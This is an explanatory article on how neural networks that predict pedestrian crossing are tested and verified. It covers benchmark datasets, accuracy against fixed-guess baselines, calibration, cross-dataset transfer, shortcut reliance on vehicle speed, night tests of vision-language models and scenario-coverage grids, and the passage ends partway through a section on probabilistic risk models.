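# Verifying neural networks that predict whether a pedestrian will cross: what tests, proofs and road records can show

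## What crossing-intent networks do and why they are hard to verify

A crossing-intent predictor is a neural network that takes a short observation of a pedestrian and outputs the probability that they will soon start to cross the road. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, come from training on recorded examples rather than from a programmer. This forecast is useful to automated vehicles because a car at city speed needs time and distance to stop, and a person at the kerb can be in the road within a second or two. Verifying the predictor means showing that its output is acceptable in all the situations where the car will rely on it. This is hard because nobody has recorded most of those situations or specified the right output for them.

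### One pedestrian, from camera to brakes

Driving software has traditionally worked in four stages: detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Suppose a woman walks along the pavement, slows at the kerb and glances up the road while a car comes towards her at 50 km/h. The detector finds her in each camera image and puts a bounding box round her, a rectangle described by four numbers (the x and y coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners). The tracker links her boxes from one image to the next, so that the software has a history of her movement. The predictor takes the last half second of that history and outputs a crossing score of, say, 0.7. The planner uses this score, the car's speed and its distance from her to decide whether to brake. All four stages run again when new images arrive a fraction of a second later.

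Errors at one stage of this chain affect the stages after it. If the tracker swaps two people who pass each other, the predictor receives part of one person's walk joined to part of the other's, a sequence that no real pedestrian produced.

Cars on sale already brake for pedestrians without any learned predictor. The Bosch engineers Herman, Wagner and colleagues (2020) explain in *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* that automatic emergency braking generally looks only one or two seconds ahead and typically just extends the pedestrian's present motion. This works for someone already walking into the road, but a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is nearly still, so the system predicts that she will stay on the pavement. Learned predictors are meant to give an earlier warning by using other signs, such as the lean of her body or the turn of her head.

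### The standard task

*Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, by Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, defined the prediction task in the form most researchers study. The network receives 16 consecutive video frames, about half a second at 30 frames per second, and predicts whether the pedestrian will start to cross. The last of these frames comes one to two seconds before the pedestrian starts to cross or, if the pedestrian never does, one to two seconds before the last frame in which the pedestrian is visible.

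The input is a sequence M = (m₁, …, m₁₆), where each m holds the system's measurements from one frame. The target A is 1 for crossing and 0 for not crossing. The network computes a number between 0 and 1, which is converted to a yes or a no using a threshold, commonly 0.5.

The gap of one to two seconds is a compromise. Kotseruba and colleagues wanted to leave time for an emergency manoeuvre, but they considered longer forecasts impractical because street scenes are too unpredictable. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 to 28 metres between the last observed frame and the pedestrian's first step. Before their work, the field had no common practice. Some networks used a single frame and others used ten seconds of video. About half took frames from the pedestrian's whole track, including frames in which he was already in the road. Including those frames inflates the score, because it is easy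 to predict that a pedestrian already in the road will cross.

The usual inputs are these:

- the bounding boxes, four numbers per frame;
- the pose, as the image coordinates of body joints (18 joints, so 36 numbers per frame);
- images, either a crop around the pedestrian or the whole scene;
- the speed of the vehicle that carries the camera.

Some networks use very little of this. *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?* (2021) presents one that uses only bounding boxes, and the paper's survey of volunteers shows how little information that is. The volunteers watched a black rectangle move across a white screen for half a second and had to guess whether the unseen person inside it would cross a second and a half later.

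*TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) traces a succession of types of crossing-intent network. Convolutional networks pass small filters over an image. Recurrent networks process the frames in order and carry a running summary forward. Transformers compute how much each frame should count in light of all the others, and graph networks represent the pedestrian, the road and nearby vehicles as linked points. Recent designs mix several of these types. The follow-up, *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026), combines boxes, speed and scene images using transformers and a graph, and keeps the 16-frame, one-to-two-second convention.

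### Intention and the act of crossing

Most crossing-intent networks predict whether a pedestrian will cross, not whether the pedestrian intends to. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, define intention as a state of mind, which nobody can observe directly, and the crossing action as crossing in front of the vehicle, which a camera can record. They found that papers use "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally often and, with few exceptions, mean predicting the action in both cases. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes*, complain of the same confusion. The usual score therefore compares the network's output with what the video later shows. A pedestrian who lets the car pass and then crosses behind it counts as a non-crosser, even if he wanted to cross.

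Where researchers do label intention, they rely on human judges. For *PIE*, a collection of driving video from Toronto, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) showed people short clips and asked of each marked pedestrian, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" Fifteen people judged every clip on a five-step scale. They agreed closely, but their agreement doesn't establish what the pedestrian intended. The researchers call true labels infeasible because someone would have to stop people on the street and interview them.

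The judges saw an intention to cross in 1,410 pedestrians, but only 512 of them crossed in front of the car and 898 did not. A network that matched the judges perfectly would therefore be wrong about nearly two thirds of the people it flagged if a planner treated its output as a forecast of crossing. Only two pedestrians crossed without the judges having seen an intention to do so.

Datasets also define "intention" differently. Rasouli and Kotseruba treat it as a fixed goal, so a person who wants to reach the shop across the road keeps that intention whatever the traffic does. In *PSI* (2021), another set of annotated driving videos, 9 to 24 annotators per video estimated whether the pedestrian meant to cross in front of the car at that moment, and marked the frame where the intention changed. A network's prediction for the same half second of video could therefore be right by one set of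 labels and wrong by the other.

Neither notion quite matches what the car needs to predict. Rasouli and colleagues mention a pedestrian at a bus stop who steps into the road to see whether the bus is coming. He neither intends to cross nor does so, but he is standing in the road. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Yielding* (2023), a patent application for an automated vehicle, proposes separate scores for intent and action, and assumes that a person without the intent to cross will not cross. That assumption is sensible for most adults most of the time, but it is a poor one for a child running after a ball.

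### The missing specification

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the output must be for which inputs. Validation means checking whether the system and its specification serve the real need on the road. For example, a specification could require the output to exceed 0.9 whenever the last eight boxes show a person in the carriageway and moving towards the car's lane. Engineers would verify the network by checking it against that rule. They would validate it by finding out whether 0.9 is high enough, or whether the rule leaves out people who stumble backwards off the kerb.

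Rules like this cover a few clear cases, and nobody has a specification for the rest. This is partly because two people can produce the same half second of boxes and then do different things, so no rule that assigns a yes or a no to each input can be right every time. The best available target is a probability, the share of people with the same recent history in the same kind of place who go on to cross. Even a rough estimate of that share exists only for the most common situations. In practice, developers use labelled examples in place of a specification, and those examples don't determine the correct output for the cases between them.

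Herman and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had thoroughly analysed what automated driving requires of pedestrian prediction. They tried to derive those requirements by studying how human drivers respond to people crossing, then working out what a forecast must provide for a car to respond similarly. The resulting requirements are a better way to judge a forecast than average accuracy because they tie it to the braking that depends on it, but they still do not specify the correct output for a given input.

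Any such statement would also need limits. The operating domain is the roads, speeds, light and weather in which engineers designed the vehicle to drive itself, and a predictor only has to work inside it. An input region is a set of possible inputs within that domain, such as all walking speeds between two values in a given light. An input region is untested if testers drew no cases from it and nobody has proved anything about how the predictor behaves there.

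### A pedestrian who watches the car

Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross can change whether they do, because the car acts on the prediction and the pedestrian watches the car. *Behavior and intent estimations of road users for autonomous vehicles* gives the example of a pedestrian at the roadside who may want to cross but will not step out unless the vehicle slows.

If a pedestrian will cross only when the car slows, two contradictory predictions from the same input would both look correct afterwards. If the network outputs a low probability of crossing, the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian stays on the kerb. If it outputs a high probability, the car slows and the pedestrian crosses.

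The columnist Geoffrey Fowler seems to have encountered something like this at his local crossing in San Francisco. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* quotes his account of stepping onto the marked crossing, looking at the approaching robotaxi to see whether it would stop, and watching it drive past. Representatives of Waymo, which runs the cars, told him the software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. If it predicted that he would wait, the prediction would appear correct in a log of the encounter, because he did wait.

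Recorded video has a related weakness. In the standard datasets, a human drove the car, and every label depends partly on how that person drove. If the driver had been more timid, more pedestrians would have crossed.

### Counting the inputs

A crossing-intent network has too many possible inputs to test them all, even in the simplest version of the task, where it receives only box coordinates and no images. Sixteen frames with four coordinates each make 64 numbers. If each number could take only ten values, which is very coarse, there would be 10⁶⁴ possible inputs. A computer that had run a billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. At the full resolution of the Toronto video, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the number of possible inputs rises to around 10²⁰².

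Most of those 10⁶⁴ inputs are nonsense, with boxes turned inside out or people who jump from one edge of the picture to the other in a thirtieth of a second. If the first box can take any of its 10⁴ values, but each coordinate can then only stay where it is or move one step either way, each new frame has 3⁴ = 81 possibilities. Fifteen new frames have 81¹⁵, so the total is about 4 × 10³² inputs. The same computer would still have covered only roughly a millionth of them.

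Chip designers routinely verify circuits that add two 64-bit numbers, even though such a circuit has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so a large number of inputs does not by itself prevent verification. Designers can verify an adder because its specification is a line of arithmetic and they know how each part of the circuit contributes to the sum. A crossing-intent predictor has no such specification, and its inner workings result from training rather than part-by-part design.

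### What training settles

Training adjusts the weights to make one number small. In Landry and Akhloufi's network that number is a weighted cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ α yᵢ log ŷᵢ + (1 − α)(1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is 1 if the i-th pedestrian in the training set crossed and 0 if not, ŷᵢ is the network's predicted probability that the pedestrian crosses, and α sets how much the pedestrians who crossed count relative to the others. Each term grows as ŷᵢ moves away from yᵢ.

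The sum includes only the N training examples, of which the Toronto data had 4,770. An input unlike any of these adds no term to L, so training does not directly constrain the network's output for it. That output is a by-product of fitting the weights to the examples. Two networks can reach the same L and still disagree about a man on crutches at dusk. The output usually changes gradually close to the examples, which is why such networks work, but the formula does not guarantee this.

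This matters most when road conditions differ from those in the recordings, which is called distribution shift. Rasouli and colleagues filmed in downtown Toronto, by day, under sunny or overcast skies. A network trained on that video and used on a wet night in another country would be relying almost entirely on by-products. There is evidence that much smaller changes also cause problems. Landry and Akhloufi point out that many published models overfit substantially, which becomes apparent when researchers train them on one public dataset and test them on another.

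### A missed crossing and a false alarm

The predictor can miss a crossing by outputting a low probability for someone who then steps out and may be hurt or killed. It can also raise a false alarm by outputting a high probability for someone who stays put, which makes the car brake unnecessarily. False alarms are mostly a nuisance, but hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a robotaxi that stops for everyone near a kerb will make slow progress through a city.

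A car should brake when carrying on would cause more harm on average than braking. Let m be the harm of a missed crossing, f the harm of a needless stop, and p the true probability that the pedestrian crosses. Carrying on causes an average harm of p × m, and braking causes an average harm of (1 − p) × f, so braking is better when p is greater than f / (f + m). If a missed crossing is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake at any probability above one per cent. This calculation is simplified, because a car can brake gently or hard and the harm depends on speed.

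The customary threshold of 0.5 is right only if missing a crosser is as bad as wrongly predicting a crossing. Hardly anyone believes this, and Kotseruba and colleagues call misclassified crossers potentially more dangerous. The weight α in the training formula does not fix the problem, because researchers set it to make up for the shortage of crossers in the data, not to reflect injuries. Safety also depends on small probabilities. If a network outputs 0.02, it matters greatly whether two in a hundred such people cross, or ten. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. A network can give the right yes or no nearly always while its small probabilities are badly off.

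### What deployed vehicles appear to use

There is little public information on whether cars in service contain a separate crossing-intent network. The best of it concerns Waymo, and it suggests that a larger model judges crossing intent as part of its work.

Waymo's older material treats whether a pedestrian will cross as a separate question. Its *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* (2022) describes how the company's cars locate people's joints in three dimensions and feed them to behaviour-prediction models, among other things to help judge whether somebody plans to cross. *Pedestrian intent yielding* (Mneimneh, Dorsey and Yan, 2024), a Waymo patent, describes using a crossing-intent prediction to determine when the car should yield. A patent records what a company wanted to protect, but is weak evidence of what runs in the vehicle.

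Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is more recent and describes the whole system. One large "foundation model" takes in camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data. Its final part predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Smaller models trained to imitate the large one run on board, and a separate layer checks the paths before the car follows them. Waymo mentions no distinct crossing-intent network. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a talk by the head of Waymo's machine-learning platform, is consistent with this, listing "agent predictions" beside "driving actions" as outputs of the same model.

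Waymo's cars still judge whether pedestrians intend to cross. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks* reports the company's statement that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, when deciding whether to stop. The public evidence suggests that this judgement no longer has to come from a single output, but Waymo's disclosures don't establish whether the same is true of other manufacturers' cars.

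Many researchers prefer to forecast paths anyway. Herman and colleagues consider a forecast path, seen from above, the best output for automated driving because planning software usually works with paths. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026), for example, describes a model that predicts 2.4 seconds of walking from 1.6 seconds of observed walking.

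When a network forecasts a pedestrian's path, the tester has to work out whether it predicts a crossing, for example by checking whether the path passes the kerb within two seconds. If the network gives several possible paths with probabilities, the tester adds up the probabilities of those that enter the road. The chosen kerb line and time limit then become part of the specification. A system that goes straight from sensor data to steering and braking may have no forecast to extract, in which case a tester can only watch whether the car slows down.

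## Tests on recorded video

Most published evidence about crossing-intent predictors comes from held-out tests, in which testers score a network on recorded pedestrians that its developers kept out of training. Nearly all the scores come from two collections of driving video, JAAD and PIE, and the best networks now classify about nine in ten clips correctly. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, partly because most of the recorded pedestrians never cross.

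### The two datasets

JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) consists of 346 short clips filmed in North America and Eastern Europe in varied weather. Researchers use two versions of it. JAAD-behaviour covers 648 pedestrians whose actions annotators described in detail, and 402 of them (62 per cent) cross. JAAD-all adds the other people visible in the same clips, for a total of 2,580 pedestrians, of whom 490 (19 per cent) cross. PIE, filmed in Toronto, has six hours of video and 1,842 pedestrians, of whom 512 (28 per cent) cross in front of the car. These counts come from *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022).

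Like PIE, JAAD is a daytime collection. Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, count only three night clips in it.

The shared benchmark of Kotseruba and colleagues specifies which recordings are for training and which are for testing. In PIE, 880 pedestrians are for training, 243 for choosing settings and 719 for the final test. Testers then cut several overlapping 16-frame clips from each pedestrian's track, so the 880 training pedestrians in PIE yield 4,770 training examples. Neighbouring clips typically share 60 per cent of their frames in PIE and 80 per cent in JAAD.

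The overlap between clips makes the test look larger than it is. Five clips of the same man walking to the same kerb count as little more than one test case, so the PIE test holds roughly 719 independent cases at most. If a network is right in 90 per cent of 719 independent cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 719), or about 1.1 percentage points, and the 95 per cent margin is about ±2.2 points. New networks often take first place by one or two points, which is smaller than that margin.

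### Current scores and the fixed guess

Papers on this task usually report five measures:

- accuracy, the share of clips the network gets right;
- precision (P), the share of clips flagged as crossing in which the pedestrian really crosses;
- recall (R), the share of crossers' clips that the network flags, so that 1 − R is the rate of missed crossings;
- F1, which combines precision and recall as 2PR / (P + R);
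- AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen crosser gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser.

An AUC of 0.5 means the network's scores do not separate the two groups at all. Unlike the other four measures, AUC does not depend on the threshold that turns a probability into a yes or no.

*Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) reports accuracies of 74 per cent on JAAD-behaviour, 93 per cent on JAAD-all and 90 per cent on PIE. Landry and Akhloufi report 89 per cent on JAAD-all and 93 per cent on PIE for TrajFusionNet+.

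A program that ignores the video and always gives the commoner answer makes a useful comparison. Its accuracy depends on the share of test clips that show crossers, which follows from the published scores. Call that share π. A network's errors consist of missed crossers, π(1 − R), and false alarms, πR(1 − P)/P, so:

1 − accuracy = π [ (1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P ]

The transformer of Li and colleagues has an accuracy of 0.899 on PIE, with P = 0.828 and R = 0.812. The equation becomes 0.101 = 0.357π, so about 28 per cent of the test clips show crossers, and a program that always answers "no" is right 72 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives a small range of shares for the other two test sets, because it uses rounded scores from different papers.

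| Test set | Always the commoner answer | Multi-context fusion transformer | TrajFusionNet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD-behaviour | 62–64% ("yes") | 74% | not reported |
| JAAD-all | 80–83% ("no") | 93% | 89% |
| PIE | 72% ("no") | 90% | 93% |

The learned networks beat the fixed guess by a wide margin on PIE, but by only 10 to 12 points on JAAD-behaviour, where nearly everyone is close to the road and might cross. Li and colleagues also list the scores of earlier networks on JAAD-behaviour, and three of them (56, 59 and 61 per cent) are lower than the score for always answering "yes".

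The transformer's figures also call for caution because its inputs are the datasets' own annotations, including whether the pedestrian is looking at the car, what hand gesture she makes and whether the traffic light is red. A car would have to estimate all of these from its sensors and would sometimes be wrong. Li and colleagues argue that perception software can supply them, but leave testing this to future work.

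The JAAD-all figure needs an extra check because JAAD-all adds people without behavioural annotations to JAAD-behaviour. If the network receives a default value in place of their gaze and gestures, that value alone identifies a group that rarely crosses. This cannot explain the whole score, because accuracy was still 90 per cent without the behavioural inputs.

Scores also fall when the network has to predict further ahead. When Li and colleagues repeated their tests with clips ending two to three seconds before the event instead of one to two, accuracy fell by five or six points on every set. Recall on JAAD-all fell from 0.99 to 0.69, which means the network missed nearly one in three clips of pedestrians who crossed, up from one in a hundred.

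Researchers have known for some time that accuracy is a weak measure. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) found that always answering "will cross" on PIE gave an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.90, while the network that Rasouli and colleagues had published with the dataset scored 0.79 and 0.87. The network did better on AUC, with 0.73 against 0.50 for the fixed answer. Most pedestrians count as positives in this test, so its labels appear to be the human judges' opinions about intention, not the crossings themselves.

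However, the network was not much better at separating the two groups. Yao and colleagues found that its average score was only 0.06 higher for the positives than for the negatives.

They claim a similar result for clips taken one to two seconds before the crossing, but their numbers support it less well. In that test, the better of the learned networks are more accurate than the fixed guess. On JAAD, the guess is always "no". Its high F1 of 0.88 seems to count non-crossers as the positives, so it is not comparable with the networks' F1 for crossers.

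### Exchanging the training sets

In 2022 Gesnouin and colleagues tested how well networks trained on one dataset predict crossing on another. They chose eleven networks that covered most designs in use at the time. Two used a single image, three were general video-recognition networks, and the other six included specialised crossing predictors that combined boxes, body pose and, in some cases, images. The researchers trained each design separately on PIE, JAAD-behaviour and JAAD-all, then tested every version on all three test sets. They left out vehicle speed because only PIE records it as a number.

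All eleven models did worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse. They transferred well only from JAAD-all to JAAD-behaviour, as expected, because JAAD-all contains JAAD-behaviour. The task, the input format and the half-second observation stayed the same throughout. Only the footage changed, including how large pedestrians appear in the image, where they stand, the light and how much of them is hidden.

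Some networks did worse than random guessing that predicts "yes" for the same share of pedestrians as cross in the data. Guessing at that rate has an expected AUC of 0.5 and an F1 equal to the share who cross, which is about 0.28 on PIE.

The study's tables give results for a milder version of the test. For each design, Gesnouin and colleagues averaged the outputs of the three trained versions, one of which had trained on the matching dataset. One network still scored an AUC of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.21 on PIE. For I3D, a general video network, the tables also give the scores from training on PIE alone. With averaging, its AUC on PIE fell from 0.72 to 0.64 and its F1 from 0.60 to 0.49.

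The ranking of the networks also changed. General video networks did about as well as those built to predict crossings, and a statistical comparison across the exchanges found that no network was clearly best. A two-point advantage on a familiar test set is therefore weak evidence of which network a carmaker should choose for a new city.

### Calibration

The same study measured calibration, which matters because a planner may need to brake at a probability of only a few per cent.

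The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers first take the network's confidence in each answer, which is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is its output. They sort the clips into M groups by confidence. If group m contains n_m of the n clips, the error is:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × | share correct in group m − average confidence in group m |

Maximum calibration error is the largest single gap. Suppose a network processes 100 clips:

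| Clips | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.055, and the maximum is 0.10.

Gesnouin and colleagues found that networks with similar classification scores could differ greatly in calibration error. On JAAD-all, after averaging, two networks had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.71 but calibration errors of 0.03 and 0.22. Across all eleven networks and three test sets, the largest gap in a single group was 0.44.

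The researchers also tried several ways to reduce I3D's calibration error. Training it first on a large collection of sports videos cut the error on PIE from about 0.21 to 0.03. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a constant fitted to spare data, gave the lowest average error of the six variants, 0.042, when the training and test data matched. With the averaged networks, which the researchers used as a stand-in for distribution shift, its error doubled to 0.085 and only one variant did worse. A correction fitted to one set of streets may therefore not suit another, which is also a concern for designs that use the network's uncertainty while driving.

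Part of the problem comes from the class weights in the training formula, which researchers commonly set in inverse proportion to each class's share. With enough data, a network trained this way on PIE learns to output

p′ = 0.72p / (0.72p + 0.28(1 − p))

where p is the true probability. A pedestrian with a 10 per cent chance of crossing gets an output of 22 per cent. That errs on the side of caution, but on JAAD-behaviour, where crossers are the majority, the same method pushes the output down to about 6 per cent.

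Expected calibration error can also make a serious underestimate of risk look small. Suppose the network outputs a crossing probability of 0.02 for a thousand clips, and a hundred of those pedestrians cross. The network is 98 per cent confident that they will not cross and is right 90 per cent of the time. That gap of 0.08 looks tolerable, but the true risk is five times the network's output. Testers concerned with braking should compare low outputs directly with how often those pedestrians cross.

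### Training on both datasets at once

Landry and Akhloufi recently tried a gentler test than the 2022 exchange. They trained each network on PIE and JAAD-all together and then tested it on each separately, with the same weights. Their reasoning was that a carmaker will not retrain its software for every place a car visits. They too had to leave out vehicle speed, and this complicates the comparison with ordinary scores. Fortunately they also tested TrajFusionNet+ without speed under ordinary training, so it is possible to separate the two effects:

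| TrajFusionNet+ | PIE accuracy | PIE F1 | PIE recall | JAAD-all accuracy | JAAD-all F1 | JAAD-all recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training, with speed | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Separate training, no speed | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Joint training, no speed | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

On PIE, F1 falls by ten points, six of which come from losing the speed input. On JAAD-all, most of the loss comes from joint training. Accuracy there hardly changes, but the network misses 38 per cent of crossers' clips, up from 16 per cent.

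AUC on JAAD-all also fell, from 0.86 to 0.78. Because AUC does not use a threshold, the drop in performance cannot be due only to the two datasets needing different thresholds, as they might since crossers are more common in PIE. Landry and Akhloufi take the drop as a sign of possible overfitting, meaning that the networks may have learned peculiarities of each dataset along with anything general about pedestrians.

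TrajFusionNet+ was still the best of the six networks on most measures. A 2022 recurrent network had the worst result. It had scored 83 per cent on JAAD-all in its original form, but after joint training it flagged every JAAD-all clip as a crossing and was right 20 per cent of the time.

These results are better than those of 2022, but the test was easier because every network had trained on footage from both collections. Scores could well drop more on footage from a third city.

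### Vehicle speed as a shortcut

A shortcut is an input that correlates with the right answer in the recordings for a reason that may not hold on the road. The clearest example is the speed of the camera car. In PIE, most people who crossed did so when the car was stopped or moving slowly, often because a human driver had already decided to let them cross.

Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, measured how much five networks depended on each input. They shuffled one input at a time among clips from similar situations, so that a pedestrian's bounding boxes might be paired with the vehicle speed from another pedestrian's clip, and recorded the drop in accuracy. Shuffling the bounding boxes lowered accuracy by 9.1 points on average, vehicle speed by 5.1, the image around the pedestrian by 4.7 and body pose by only 1.3.

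Azarmi and colleagues also trained a network on vehicle speed alone, and it still reached an AUC of 0.83. They conclude that such a network seems to learn the driver's behaviour instead of the pedestrian's.

Relying on the car's speed leads the networks to miss crossings when that speed is misleading. Azarmi and colleagues picked out 17 clips in which a pedestrian crossed while the car was accelerating, and each of the five networks recognised between two and seven of them. In another 28 clips, the pedestrian crossed while the car had a green light, typically as it turned into the road the pedestrian was crossing. The networks recognised between 21 and 46 per cent of these crossings. Seventeen clips are too few for a precise error rate, but all five networks failed on most of them, and these are some of the situations in which a missed crossing would be most dangerous.

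Li and colleagues' results support this. When they removed inputs one at a time on PIE, accuracy fell most without vehicle motion, from 90 to 83 per cent. Boxes alone gave 75 per cent on PIE, three points better than always answering "no", but 72 per cent on JAAD-all, which is worse than that baseline. Boxes may matter so much in the shuffling test because they give the pedestrian's position, and the other inputs are of little use without it.

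Azarmi and colleagues propose replacing the car's speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes. This rate also reflects the pedestrian's movement, but using it does not remove the shortcut. When a pedestrian stands still ahead of the car, the distance shrinks at almost exactly the car's speed, so the rate still reveals the driver's decision to brake.

### Night footage and general-purpose models

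Takken and You built NightSteps to fill the gap in night footage. They recorded an hour of driving in Amsterdam and added online dashcam videos from Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Madrid, New York and Tokyo. The dataset has 244 labelled pedestrians, 61 of whom cross.

They tested two vision-language models and five human volunteers on it, but no specialised crossing predictor. Vision-language models are general-purpose systems that take images and text and answer in text. Each model and volunteer received the same 115 two-second clips, 32 of which showed someone about to cross.

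| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 72% | none flagged | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 35% | 53% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 62% | 66% |
| Five volunteers, average | 88% | 76% | 86% |

Gemini did worse than the fixed guess. ChatGPT got eight more of the 115 clips right than the fixed guess did, but chance could account for much of that lead. It also missed 11 of the 32 pedestrians who crossed, even though the clips ran right up to the moment of crossing, which made the task easier than the usual benchmark. The people did clearly better than either model.

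These results are weak evidence about the effect of darkness, because Takken and You did not run the same test on daytime clips. One person assigned all the labels, and each city contributed so few crossers that its separate score is close to meaningless. ChatGPT's perfect result in Tokyo, for example, is based on four crossings.

The individual failures are more informative. In New York a lamppost briefly hid a poorly lit pedestrian and the detector lost her. All five volunteers still followed her and answered correctly, but Gemini answered incorrectly. In Buenos Aires a pedestrian came out quickly from behind a large object and stopped at the last moment. Both models answered correctly, but every volunteer was wrong. In Madrid a man waited at the kerb and crossed when his light turned green. Both models and all the volunteers got this wrong, and better night vision would not have helped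 because the light was not visible in the clip.

### From a score to the road

A network's score on held-out clips estimates its average error on pedestrians who resemble those in the test set, in clips selected the same way. Such scores can support a claim such as "this network makes fewer mistakes than that one on daytime streets in Toronto", if the difference is larger than the sampling error.

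An average score can hide a complete failure in a rare situation. Azarmi and colleagues tested 892 cases, of which 17 (1.9 per cent) were pedestrians who crossed in front of an accelerating car. A network could get all 17 wrong and lose less than two percentage points of accuracy. PIE has no clips of wet nights in Toronto, so a PIE score doesn't measure how well a network handles them. Simulated footage can fill some of these gaps if it is realistic enough.

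The benchmark also doesn't penalize a network for flagging people far too early, because its clips of people who cross all end shortly before the first step. In a car, the predictor must run the whole time, since nobody can tell it when that step will come. A network meant to predict one or two seconds ahead should output "no" for someone who will cross in eight seconds, but the benchmark never includes that moment.

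A score per clip also does not translate easily into stops per journey. TrajFusionNet+'s precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 5.6 per cent of the PIE clips of people who do not cross. On a street with 20 similar people who stay on the pavement, that would mean about one false alarm, on average, each time the software updates its predictions. The car's designers would have to smooth or filter the output, and the filtered system's performance would then be what matters, but the benchmark does not test it.

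Finally, tests on recorded video can't show how the network's output affects the car. Once the network helps set the car's speed, its output affects one of its own most important inputs. If the car speeds up, a network that relies on speed may lower its estimate of the probability that a pedestrian will cross, which could lead the planner to keep going. Checking for this requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's outputs move the vehicle and so change what its sensors record next.

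## Scenario coverage and how many tests would be enough

Scenario coverage is the share of driving situations on a defined list or grid that tests have included. Testers divide the operating domain into these situations, then use coverage to find gaps that an accuracy score does not reveal, such as PIE's lack of night footage, and to decide where to test next. The result depends heavily on how they drew up the list. Even full coverage of a complete list does not show how often the car would fail in each situation. Estimating that depends on how many times the car has encountered the situation.

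### A grid for crossing pedestrians

A situation grid has an axis for each factor that might matter and a cell for each combination of values. A modest grid for people who may cross could have six factors:

| Factor | Values | Cells so far |
|---|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night with street lamps, night without | 4 |
| Road | two-lane street, wider road, junction | 12 |
| Occlusion | visible, partly hidden, emerging from behind something | 36 |
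| Age | child, adult, older adult | 108 |
| Gait | walking, running, using a stick or wheelchair | 324 |
| Group size | alone, pair, larger group | 972 |

Adding four kinds of weather and five bands of car speed would bring the total to 19,440 cells. At ten runs per cell and five minutes per run, testing them all on a single track would take almost two years, day and night. Each cell also covers a range of inputs, so a few runs inside it don't rule out failures between the tested conditions.

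Testers can shrink the grid by removing impossible combinations and by putting groups of factors in separate grids. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) does both, producing five grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells, or 252 in total. A single grid combining all five could have up to 80 million cells. The separate grids have far fewer because they leave out interactions between the groups, such as an ageing camera in bad weather.

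Measuring coverage one factor at a time requires even fewer tests. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100 per cent coverage of pedestrian and cyclist speed because its tests included all five chosen values, from 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second. It also reports 100 per cent coverage of seven car speeds. Seven runs would be enough to achieve both figures, but they would test only 7 of the 35 speed combinations. The highest pedestrian speed tested, 9 km/h, is also slower than a sprinting child.

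Combinatorial testing is a compromise in which every pair of values appears together in at least one run. Fewer than twenty well-chosen runs can do this for the six-factor grid above. They would include someone running in the dark, but might not include a child running in the dark from behind a van. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes in its review of the field that such methods lack a systematic way to determine how much coverage is meaningful.

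### Adding probabilities to the grid

A grid can also hold estimates of risk. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk this way for a warehouse robot. Its grid has 16 situations, which combine four yes-or-no factors: whether the robot is passing through a door, whether a fixed obstacle is in its path, whether a person is present and whether another robot is present.

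A Markov chain connects the situations. In this kind of model, the chance of moving to any situation depends only on the current one. When nothing is nearby, the robot has an 85 per cent chance of staying in that situation at the next step. It has a 6 per cent chance of passing through a door, 5 per cent of meeting another robot, 3 per cent of meeting a person and 1 per cent of failing, for example by hitting something. Software then calculates the chance of a failure in fewer than ten steps.

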